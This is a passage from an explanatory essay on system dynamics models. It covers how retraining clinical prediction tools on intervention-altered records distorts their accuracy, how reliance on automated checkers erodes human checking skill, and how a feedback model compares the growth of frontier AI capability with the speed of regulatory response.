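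*Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops on early warning scores, which identify ward patients at risk of needing intensive care or dying. Nurses in Duke's health system had ignored one such alert 86% of the time. One of the two hospitals in the project still uses that alert, which can fire at any time, while the other uses a machine-learning score designed for shift changes. The researchers are still building their stock-and-flow model, but the project could provide a better test because they could check whether the model can explain adoption at both hospitals.

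### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

The Duke simulation treats the score's accuracy as fixed. In practice, acting on a tool's warnings can change how accurate it appears.

Suppose 1,000 patients enter intensive care, and 100 of them would die without extra treatment. A tool flags 200 patients, including 90 of those 100. Staff give the flagged patients extra treatment, which saves 30 of the 90.

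| | Without extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who die | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who survive | 110 | 140 |
| Unflagged patients who die | 10 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 45% | 30% |

All 30 saved patients count as false alarms because their records contain a warning and no death, even though the tool's predictions were as good as before.

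A tool retrained on these records will predict a 30% risk for the flagged group. If staff give extra treatment only when the predicted risk is above 40%, patients in this group will no longer receive it, and 45% of them will die. Those deaths will raise the group's predicted risk at the next retraining. This is a balancing loop with a delay, so the predictions can swing back and forth.

Repeatedly retrained risk scores can also settle at a misleading value. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, retraining might leave the score at 30%. The score then matches the records, but the patient gets milder treatment than the untreated risk of 50% would justify.

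The loop becomes reinforcing if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model puts the chance of survival for such patients at zero.

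### Simulated damage from retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, estimated how much damage this feedback could do. They simulated interventions using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. For a chosen share of correct warnings, from 5% to 75%, they changed the recorded outcome as if staff had prevented the harm.

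They simulated three situations:

- Retraining: they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it on the altered records.
- Building a new model: hospitals first used a model that predicts kidney injury, then developed one that predicts death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a later death, so some deaths disappeared from the new model's training data.
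- Using two models at once: when staff acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction was out of date.

In the first two situations, they set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. For two models used at once, they measured effective accuracy, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid. The ranges in the last column are relative losses, not percentage points, and come from the final version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023).

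| Situation | Example | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining once | Specificity falls from 0.44 to 0.27 when staff prevent 5% of correctly predicted deaths | 9–39% |
| Building a new model | Specificity falls from 0.63 to 0.54 when staff prevent 50% of correctly predicted kidney injuries | 8–15% |
| Using two models at once | Effective accuracy for death falls from 0.49 to 0.35 when staff act on 75% of correct warnings | 1–28% |

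The 39% loss is larger than the usual loss from retraining. It comes from a single period in which even the unaffected model had a specificity of 0.44, below its average of 0.60. Across all the retrainings, preventing 5% of predicted deaths lowered average specificity to 0.48, a loss of 20%, and preventing 50% lowered it to 0.41. Most of the loss came in the first few rounds, after which performance was fairly stable.

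Prevented deaths may not explain all of the loss either. The simulation also assumes that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly expects to survive die because staff pay them less attention. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, a model that predicts 90% of those deaths with a specificity of 0.44 correctly predicts that 396 patients will survive. Neglect then adds about four deaths, while preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths removes four or five. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but their headline figures combine the two effects.

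The researchers tried giving the model information about which patients were treated because of a warning, and they also tried removing those patients from the training data. Neither remedy fully restored performance.

This study simulates feedback by processing batches of patient records and has no equations for rates of change, so it is not a stock-and-flow model. A modeller could represent the altered records as a stock that grows as staff prevent harm and shrinks only when developers discard old data.

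### What researchers have found since

The Vaid study tested models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from tables of measurements. Later work has clarified the problem with such models and found a related one in language models.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated models whose true accuracy never changed. When warnings raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of warnings that looked correct was about 65% too low. A hospital could easily retrain or abandon a good tool on that evidence. They propose a correction, which in simplified form is:

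true share of correct warnings = recorded share + (harms prevented per patient / share of patients flagged)

In the intensive care example, staff prevented 30 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 3%, and the tool flagged 20% of patients. The corrected figure is 30% + (3% / 20%) = 45%, which matches the true value. A real hospital wouldn't know how many deaths it had prevented, so it would have to estimate the number from the treatment's effect and how much more often staff now gave the treatment. Any unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients could bias that estimate.

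A hospital can't tell from steady accuracy alone whether a prediction tool is helping patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with short predicted survival. Those patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy, so without it they die sooner than before. The model now separates short from long survival even better, although its use has harmed patients.

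Language models now write some of the medical record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted an unconfirmed diagnosis into patients' notes, worded as a possibility, and asked a language model to summarise each hospital stay. The main model they tested repeated the diagnosis in about 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's main illness and 16% when it wasn't. Standard quality scores didn't reveal the problem. The percentages are rough, because a clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged only 14 of the inserted diagnoses to be unsupported. Half of those 14 still reached the summary.

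Retraining on AI-written records could do more damage. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained each generation of a model only on the previous generation's output. By the fourth generation, a sample of its radiology reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. This is an extreme case, because hospitals are unlikely to discard all their human-written records. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety.

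### Before and after deployment

The Duke researchers checked their model with the people it describes, and Vaid and colleagues used real patients' records. Neither team compared its simulation with what happened after a real tool came into use.

| | Sperber and colleagues | Vaid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main check | Staff reviewed the diagram, and three runs tested its logic | Results showed similar trends in two health systems |
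| Still untested | Fit to Duke's records of use and readmissions | Whether real interventions alter records as much as assumed |
| Before deployment | Make sure staff will see a benefit in their daily work | Simulate the plan for updating the model at each site |
| After deployment | Keep a champion for the tool, and show staff results on a dashboard | Record which predictions staff acted on, and issue new ones when treatment changes |

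The advice about simulating updates comes from the 2023 version of the Vaid study, as summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Neither study reports that its results led a hospital to change a tool.

A hospital would need to combine the two sets of advice carefully. If the dashboard showed only how often warnings came true, it would count every prevented readmission as a false alarm. Staff would then find the tool less useful, which would weaken the reinforcing loop that the dashboard was meant to strengthen.

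One way to get a fair comparison is to withhold the score from some randomly chosen patients and use their outcomes to update the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Women in the holdout group would get no score, and their doctors would decide as usual whether to prescribe aspirin. The group would need to be large enough to update the score accurately but no larger, because the women in it would miss the score's benefits. The researchers argue that holding no one out can be less ethical, because every patient then gets a less accurate score. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a score becomes harder to justify once the score is part of standard care.

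Another option is not to retrain the model. Public Health Scotland planned to calculate a new national score for emergency admissions from fresh patient data every month while leaving the model unchanged. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, found that a version trained on data up to May 2014 performed about equally well through 2017. But nobody was acting on the new score in those years, so the test couldn't show how using it would affect its accuracy. Family doctors could already see an earlier version's scores while the training data were accumulating, so the effects of those scores may also have shaped the new model.

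## Human checking skill behind an automated checker

Heavy use of an automated tool can change both the records developers use to retrain it and the skills of the people who check its work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The central one, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is that as automation takes over more of the work, operators lose the skills and awareness they would need to step in, so they are least prepared when it matters most. The paper argues that this is now happening to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers, also lists skill decay among the long-term effects of automation.

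Bainbridge's irony leaves open how much skill an organisation should keep, how long it lasts and how quickly people can rebuild it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, address these questions with a model that represents people's ability to find errors without help as a stock. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their opening example, a company's staff use an automated checker to help them review software changes. Company policy is that experienced staff will review the changes themselves if the checker breaks down, but they may no longer be able to.

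### Skill as a stock

The stock equation is short:

skill next period = q × skill now + new skill from practice and training

The share of skill that survives from one period to the next is q. In the main illustration q is 0.85, so people lose 15% of their skill each period unless they practise or train. The length of a period is unspecified. Skill holds steady when the inflow from practice and training equals the loss. For example, an inflow of 0.77 per period sustains a skill level of about 5.1, because 15% of 5.1 is about 0.77.

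Gan and Gan's model is an economic optimisation model with a stock-and-flow core rather than a conventional system dynamics study. In most system dynamics models, flows follow rules that describe how people actually make decisions, including bad ones. The simulated NASA managers, for instance, mistook a run of safe launches for safety. The organisation in Gan and Gan's model knows how fast skill decays and how often the checker fails. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost, including the harm from missed errors, so complacency can't explain a low level of skill.

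### Why a better checker can lower investment in skill

The model uses signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well people tell errors from correct work. With the settings in the illustration, the formula is:

share of errors detected = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker's contribution) − 1.645)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The 0.25 represents what people can see without special training, and the 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%. The checker contributes 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is, and 0 when it fails.

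Raising staff skill from 1 to 2 increases detection by 9.4 percentage points with the weakest checker, from 58.9% to 68.3%. With the strongest, the gain is only 0.2 points, because the checker and staff together already find more than 99% of errors. During a checker failure, the extra skill adds 14.3 points whichever checker the organisation normally uses.

In the illustration, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, so the extra skill adds a long-run average of 10.4 points with the weakest checker (0.8 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 14.3) and 3.0 points with the strongest. Practice and training cost the same in both cases, so an organisation with a better checker pays for less of them.

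This result depends on people adding useful information even while the checker works. If their skill mattered only when the checker failed, a better checker would not by itself reduce the value of that skill. Some tools also make expertise more valuable, such as those whose results only an expert can interpret. Even in this formula, skill and the checker can reinforce each other when the limit on false alarms is very strict (below about 2.3%) and people are catching fewer than half the errors.

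### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan compared three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each has gone a long time without a failure, and then its checker stops working for 30 periods. "Practice kept" is the share of routine work that staff still do themselves for practice.

| Checker | Practice kept | Skill | Detection while it works | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
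|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The strongest checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But when it first fails, staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weakest checker. People with no special training would detect 12.6%.

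The gap narrows from 53 points to 6 within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once. But under the model's probabilities an interruption lasts a little over eight periods on average, so many would end before staff had caught up. The rapid recovery also depends on the assumption that new training takes effect in the next period.

These percentages come from invented settings and a worst-case starting point. When Gan and Gan averaged over many simulated interruptions, including some that came soon after an earlier one, the organisation with the strongest checker detected about 28% of errors in the first period of a failure.

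### How much skill to hold in reserve

Training often takes longer than one period to have an effect. Gan and Gan illustrate this delay with a separate example in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first counts four periods after the checker fails. The organisation needs a skill level of at least 1 at every decision.

It has to make four decisions before the new training helps: one when the checker fails and one in each of the next three periods. Skill declines between decisions, so there are three losses to cover, not four:

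| Periods since the failure | Skill if it starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The required starting stock is therefore 1/0.9³, or 1.372. In general:

starting skill needed = required skill / q^(delay − 1)

An organisation that starts with exactly the skill it needs will fall short at the second decision, however good its retraining plan is.

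Training already under way reduces the reserve the organisation needs. If a course due to finish two periods after the failure will add 0.2 to the stock, the organisation needs to start with only 1.125. By the last decision it will have 0.729 × 1.125 from its original skill and 0.9 × 0.2 from the course, which add up to 1. It could also start with less if checking by hand during the failure kept people in practice, or if outside experts could arrive sooner.

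This calculation is the part of the work closest to system dynamics, since it uses only a stock, a rate of loss and a delay. It would hold even if an organisation chose its training budget badly, or if people lost their skill for reasons unrelated to automation.

### Average performance or a minimum standard

Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. Which organisation is safer depends on whether the aim is to catch as many errors as possible overall or to perform acceptably at all times.

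A minimum standard for staff skill can be fairly cheap. Gan and Gan tested a rule that staff must always be able to detect at least half of all errors without the checker. The rule did not raise total costs with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already kept enough skill to meet it. With the strongest checker, it raised total costs by about 15%.

Organisations can also change how they work during a failure. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepted false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5%, its staff would initially detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, but they would also hold up more correct work for a second look. Other options are to postpone decisions, suspend the service or keep a second checker.

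Uptime alone is a poor guide to how much skill an organisation will keep. Two checkers could both be available 80% of the time, with one failing often but briefly and the other rarely but for long periods. In the model, long failures give the organisation more reason to rebuild skill once a failure has begun, but less reason to maintain it beforehand. Skill also depends on how much of the harm from missed errors the organisation bears. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of this harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

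### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The closest real-world evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 these centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compares the adenoma detection rate in unaided procedures from the three months before the centres introduced the AI and the three months after. This rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

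The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Lost practice is not an obvious explanation either. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 analysed procedures without it, only 18% fewer unaided procedures than before. Under Gan and Gan's stock equation, a cut of that size would lower skill by at most 18%, and only gradually. The doctors also averaged almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in effort, which could reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

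The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could have mattered. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is below the unaided rate before AI was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. This is possibly because the later patients had fewer adenomas. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

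In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, in which a doctor defers to a wrong suggestion, from "skill reallocation", in which a doctor practises one part of a task less and attends more to others. They consider reallocation harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed without AI. In reply, the Polish researchers who conducted the study described it as hypothesis-generating.

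A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the percentage of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate was hardly higher after AI was removed than before it was introduced.

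Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm might therefore be temporary. Gan and Gan's model also predicts that the deficit will be worst at the start of an interruption and then shrink. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed an average of 174 procedures each after the AI's removal, so a brief dip might not show in their overall rate. Comparing the earliest of these procedures with the later ones would test the model better. There are fewer data on the less experienced doctors, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

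Another study followed 53 doctors for three years while they worked both with and without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with initially high detection rates kept improving in their unaided procedures, and the others showed no significant change. But ordinary learning over three years could mask some loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of AI in diagnosis and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on it does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

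### Pilots and reactor operators

Gan and Gan summarise the longer record from aviation. Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. This fits the idea of skill as a stock that drains without practice, because total experience would otherwise count for more.

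In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually. In a stock-and-flow model of pilot skill, manual flying is an inflow, and the FAA had asked airlines to increase it without measuring it.

Other US rules set a minimum amount of practice:

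- An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.
- A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. One who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.
- Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year, and their retraining includes practice for specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

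The shift requirement sets a minimum inflow of practice, and the annual test checks the stock of skill. These rules are evidence that regulators worry about losing skill, but not that three landings or seven shifts are enough to maintain it.

None of this evidence isolates the mechanism in Gan and Gan's model, in which a better checker reduces practice or training, the reduction lowers unaided skill, and new training restores that skill after a delay. The Polish study measured detection but could not separate skill from effort or changes in the patients. The pilot studies link practice to performance, but pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, such as enthusiasm for it. No study followed an organisation that cut training because its checker had improved.

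### Measuring the reserve

Gan and Gan propose that organisations estimate the model's quantities from tests. Staff would examine cases with known answers, some containing deliberately planted errors, both with and without the checker. The tests need to include correct work too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The score is:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work wrongly flagged)

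The function z reverses Φ. Suppose staff without the checker catch 50% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct work. Then d′ is 0 + 1.645, and its square is 2.71. Subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people would score leaves a skill level of 2.46. If the same staff catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and still wrongly flag 5% of correct work, the square of d′ rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25.

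Managers could then compare the staff's skill with a target. Detecting 90% of errors without the checker, at the same rate of false alarms, would require a skill level of 8.31, more than three times what these staff have. If skill declined by 15% a period and training took four periods to raise it, the staff would need a level of 8.31/0.85³, or about 13.5, when the checker failed.

The organisation should also run the checker alone on the same test. If it scores better than its measured contribution to the staff's results would suggest, staff may be ignoring good evidence, deferring to the checker too readily or relying on the same clues as it does. If its score falls on new cases, it may be failing unnoticed. The organisation would estimate how fast skill decays by repeating the staff tests and recording how much staff practised and trained in between. Records of how long trainees take to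 become competent would give the training delay.

A small test could show that the staff in the example were far below a 90% target, but it would be too imprecise to measure how fast their skill decays. With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, the square of d′ has a standard error of about 0.8, while it would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice. Measuring the rate of decay would take many more cases, longer gaps between tests or results pooled from many people.

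Others have also suggested regular work or tests with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule such practice and to track performance with and without AI separately. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a simple "drift rate", the change in a person's unaided score divided by the time between tests. This rate would reveal a decline, but unlike Gan and Gan's regression, it doesn't separate the natural loss of skill from the effect of practice.

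Gan and Gan recommend testing the mechanism by giving teams a checker in a random order, so that researchers can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. Researchers would record practice and training throughout, and periodically remove the checker to measure unaided detection. They would separately assign extra training at random to see whether it can replace the lost practice. If unaided skill stayed level while practice fell, the assumed rate of skill decay would be too high for that task. If modest training were enough to maintain unaided skill, an organisation could rely on a better checker without weakening its reserve of human checking skill. Gan and Gan report no organisation that has used the proposed tests or the model to set a training requirement.

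## Frontier AI development and its regulation

The organisation in Gan and Gan's model can rebuild its checking skill once the checker fails. Governments regulating frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, have a harder task because AI keeps improving while they prepare a response. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (Will Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of AI capability, the harm it does to the public and the regulation that follows.

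The team built the model during AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme. According to the project's summary in *AI Safety Camp 11*, the aim was to map routes to an international treaty pausing AI development. The model would not assume that a treaty was the best policy, but it was intended to inform the strategy of the campaign group PauseAI and its allies.

### Reality, perception and response

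The team began with "causal stories", plain-English accounts of how one thing in AI leads to another. Some members searched the research literature for evidence for and against each story, while others drew maps linking the stories. The team included a variable in the model only if it helped complete a feedback loop relevant to limiting AI capability. The model therefore can't be used to compare such limits with other kinds of AI policy.

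The finished model has three layers:

- Reality contains the technical and commercial forces that drive AI development.
- Perception contains the harms that AI does now and the future harms that people expect.
- Response contains public concern, activism and industry lobbying, which together shape national and international regulation.

Regulation then slows development in the first layer. This closes a balancing loop in which more capable AI does more harm, the harm causes public grievance, and the grievance leads to regulation that limits capability.

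Several reinforcing loops work against regulation. Better AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment, and both lead to still better AI. As the economy comes to depend on AI, AI companies have more money and more reason to lobby against limits. Weaker limits then let the industry grow faster. Voluntary commitments can help companies resist limits by making binding rules seem unnecessary.

Safety researchers can use better AI to find ways of controlling AI, but they compete with capability researchers for resources, and the systems they need to control keep getting more powerful.

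### A scale from 0 to 1

Every variable runs from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and the team says many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. Nobody has measured where today's AI falls on this scale, and the starting value chosen affects how soon capability reaches 1. If capability doubled every 3.6 months, it would take twelve months from 0.1, but less than five from 0.4.

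The scale also smooths out events. Public anger often follows a single shocking incident, but the model uses an "incident rate", which is closer to an average. A hypothetical 5% chance of a disaster each month would become a steady 0.05 disasters a month. Public anger in the model would then build gradually, whereas real people might ignore the risk for two years and then demand a law within a week of a disaster.

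### When regulation can catch up

The team also made a much smaller model, with one stock that grows by itself, the capacity, and another that holds it back, the limiter. They describe its behaviour in words. The equations below are a reconstruction from that description, with C for capability and L for the level to which regulation would limit it:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = c(C − L)

The left-hand sides are rates of change. Capability grows in proportion to how far it exceeds the limit, and a is the rate at which it would grow with no limit at all. Regulators respond to the same gap, and c is the rate at which they turn it into tighter control. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to the gap:

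d(C − L)/dt = (a − c)(C − L)

The gap therefore grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate a − c, which gives three possible outcomes:

- If c is less than a, the gap keeps widening and capability grows exponentially.
- If c equals a, the gap stays the same and capability grows linearly.
- If c is greater than a, the gap closes and capability levels off.

In the last case, capability stops at:

final capability = starting capability + a × starting gap / (c − a)

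Petillo and colleagues report these three outcomes. They add that the other settings change only the timing and the final level, which is consistent with the equations. For instance, a smaller starting gap lowers the level at which capability stops growing, but cannot turn exponential growth into a plateau.

### How fast regulation would have to be

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a growth rate that can illustrate the speed required. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The doubling time is 0.3 years, so the growth rate is:

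a = ln 2 / 0.3 = 2.3 a year

The table shows the equations' results at that rate, with capability starting at 1 (in arbitrary units) and regulation starting at 0. The second column expresses c as a response time, the time regulators would take to close half the gap if capability stayed constant.

| c, per year | Time to close half the gap | Capability after 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
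| 0 | Never | 10.1 | 102 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 7.2 months | 5.4 | 19 | No limit |
| 2.3 | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 5.6 | No limit |
| 3.5 | 2.4 months | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 4.6 | 1.8 months | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

To stop the growth, regulators would have to close half the gap in less time than capability takes to double, and legislatures rarely work that fast.

However, time horizon is not the model's capability variable. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. The rate also varies with the period and tasks chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would make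 *a* about 1.2.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

The small model requires that missing information. If true capability were the square root of time horizon, AI models would keep the same ranking, but capability would double every 7.2 months instead of 3.6, and regulators would need to be only half as fast. The time-horizon data do not show which doubling time is right.

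### What delay does

In the small model, regulators immediately see the gap and act on it. In the full model, the path from an advance in AI to a new rule has many steps, each with a delay and a loss. People have to notice a harm, blame AI for it and put pressure on politicians, who have to pass a law and enforce it.

In a hypothetical example, there are five steps from concern to response, and each takes two months and passes on 70% of the concern that reaches it. The response comes after ten months and reflects 17% of the original concern (0.7⁵). Over those ten months, capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows nearly sevenfold.

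The reconstructed equations can include a delay if regulators respond to the gap as it was some time ago. For a delay of τ years, where τ is longer than 1/a (about five months here), growth stops only if:

c > e^(aτ − 1) / τ

With a one-year delay, c has to be at least 1.6 times a, and with a two-year delay it has to be eight times a. The delay has an even larger effect on the final level of capability. If c is twice a and there is no delay, capability doubles and then stops growing. With a one-year delay, it grows more than a thousandfold over four and a half years before it stops.

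Incidents that fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious" incident may never reach a regulator through the act's reporting requirement. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the definition covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI considers only the last of these plausibly relevant to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

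Politics can delay the response even when the information arrives. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global governance may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction have become too severe. In the model, the limiter would hardly grow until the gap was already large.

Petillo and colleagues conclude that anything that shortens or skips a step could be critical. They suggest that transparency laws may matter more than they seem to if these laws help governments respond faster to later incidents. A step can also amplify concern instead of weakening it, as when the public overreacts to an incident or a politician acts before voters demand it. If one step in the five-step example doubled the concern instead of passing on 70% of it, the final strength would rise from 17% to 48%.

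### Proposals for pacing AI

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow AI development before a disaster forced governments to act. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published tentative ideas for US regulation in August, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal study that cites the AI Futures Project's proposals, considers how to pace AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

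In November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its provisions for outside testing and for evaluators working inside AI companies would shorten the perception delay, because regulators could learn of a danger before it harmed the public. Giving the government power to block risky training would shorten the response delay, because officials would not need a new law for each case.

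Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would lower *a* instead of raising *c*. If companies produce a new generation every six months and the wait adds two or three months to each cycle, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to between 4.8 and 5.4, and *a* would fall from 2.3 to between 1.5 and 1.7. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

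Amodei opposes a general pause. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticises pause proposals that set no conditions for resuming development, and calls such a pause "merely a deferral". It also quotes Anthropic's warning that companies or countries would have an enormous incentive to secretly break a pause agreement.

The small model supports the point about deferral. Suppose c is 1.2 and a is 2.3, so regulation is too slow. If everyone stops development for six months, regulators close 45% of the gap in that time. Once development resumes at the old speed, the gap returns to its original size in about six and a half months. A pause has a lasting effect only if regulators use the time to become faster, or if development resumes more slowly.

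A government that adopted such rules would still have to worry about the lobbying loop. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit. The AI Safety Camp model mainly treats capture as industry weakening or delaying limits, so it would need another loop to represent large companies using strict rules against smaller rivals.

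### Do invented numbers look like knowledge?

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting precise numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. For example, a graph of "public grievance" rising from 0.3 to 0.6 looks like measured data, although nobody has measured grievance.

Petillo and colleagues reply that building the model had the opposite effect on them. Making vague beliefs exact enough to calculate with exposed assumptions they had never examined and showed them how much they didn't know. They see the causal structure as the main value of the work and the simulation mostly as a consistency check. Someone who disagrees with the result can look for the particular link that caused it.

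This is a good defence of building a model, but it helps less with reading one. The builders watched each number being made up, but the team intended the model for campaigners and policymakers, who can adjust a few settings and see a curve without having seen where the numbers came from. Anyone using the model would need to read the documentation as well as the graph.

The team checked the output by reconsidering the logic whenever a run produced an implausible result. This adds to the problem because, like the expert reviews of NASA's model, it mostly compares the model with what people already believe. The team acknowledges that combining so many uncertain claims makes the end result "somewhat arbitrary".

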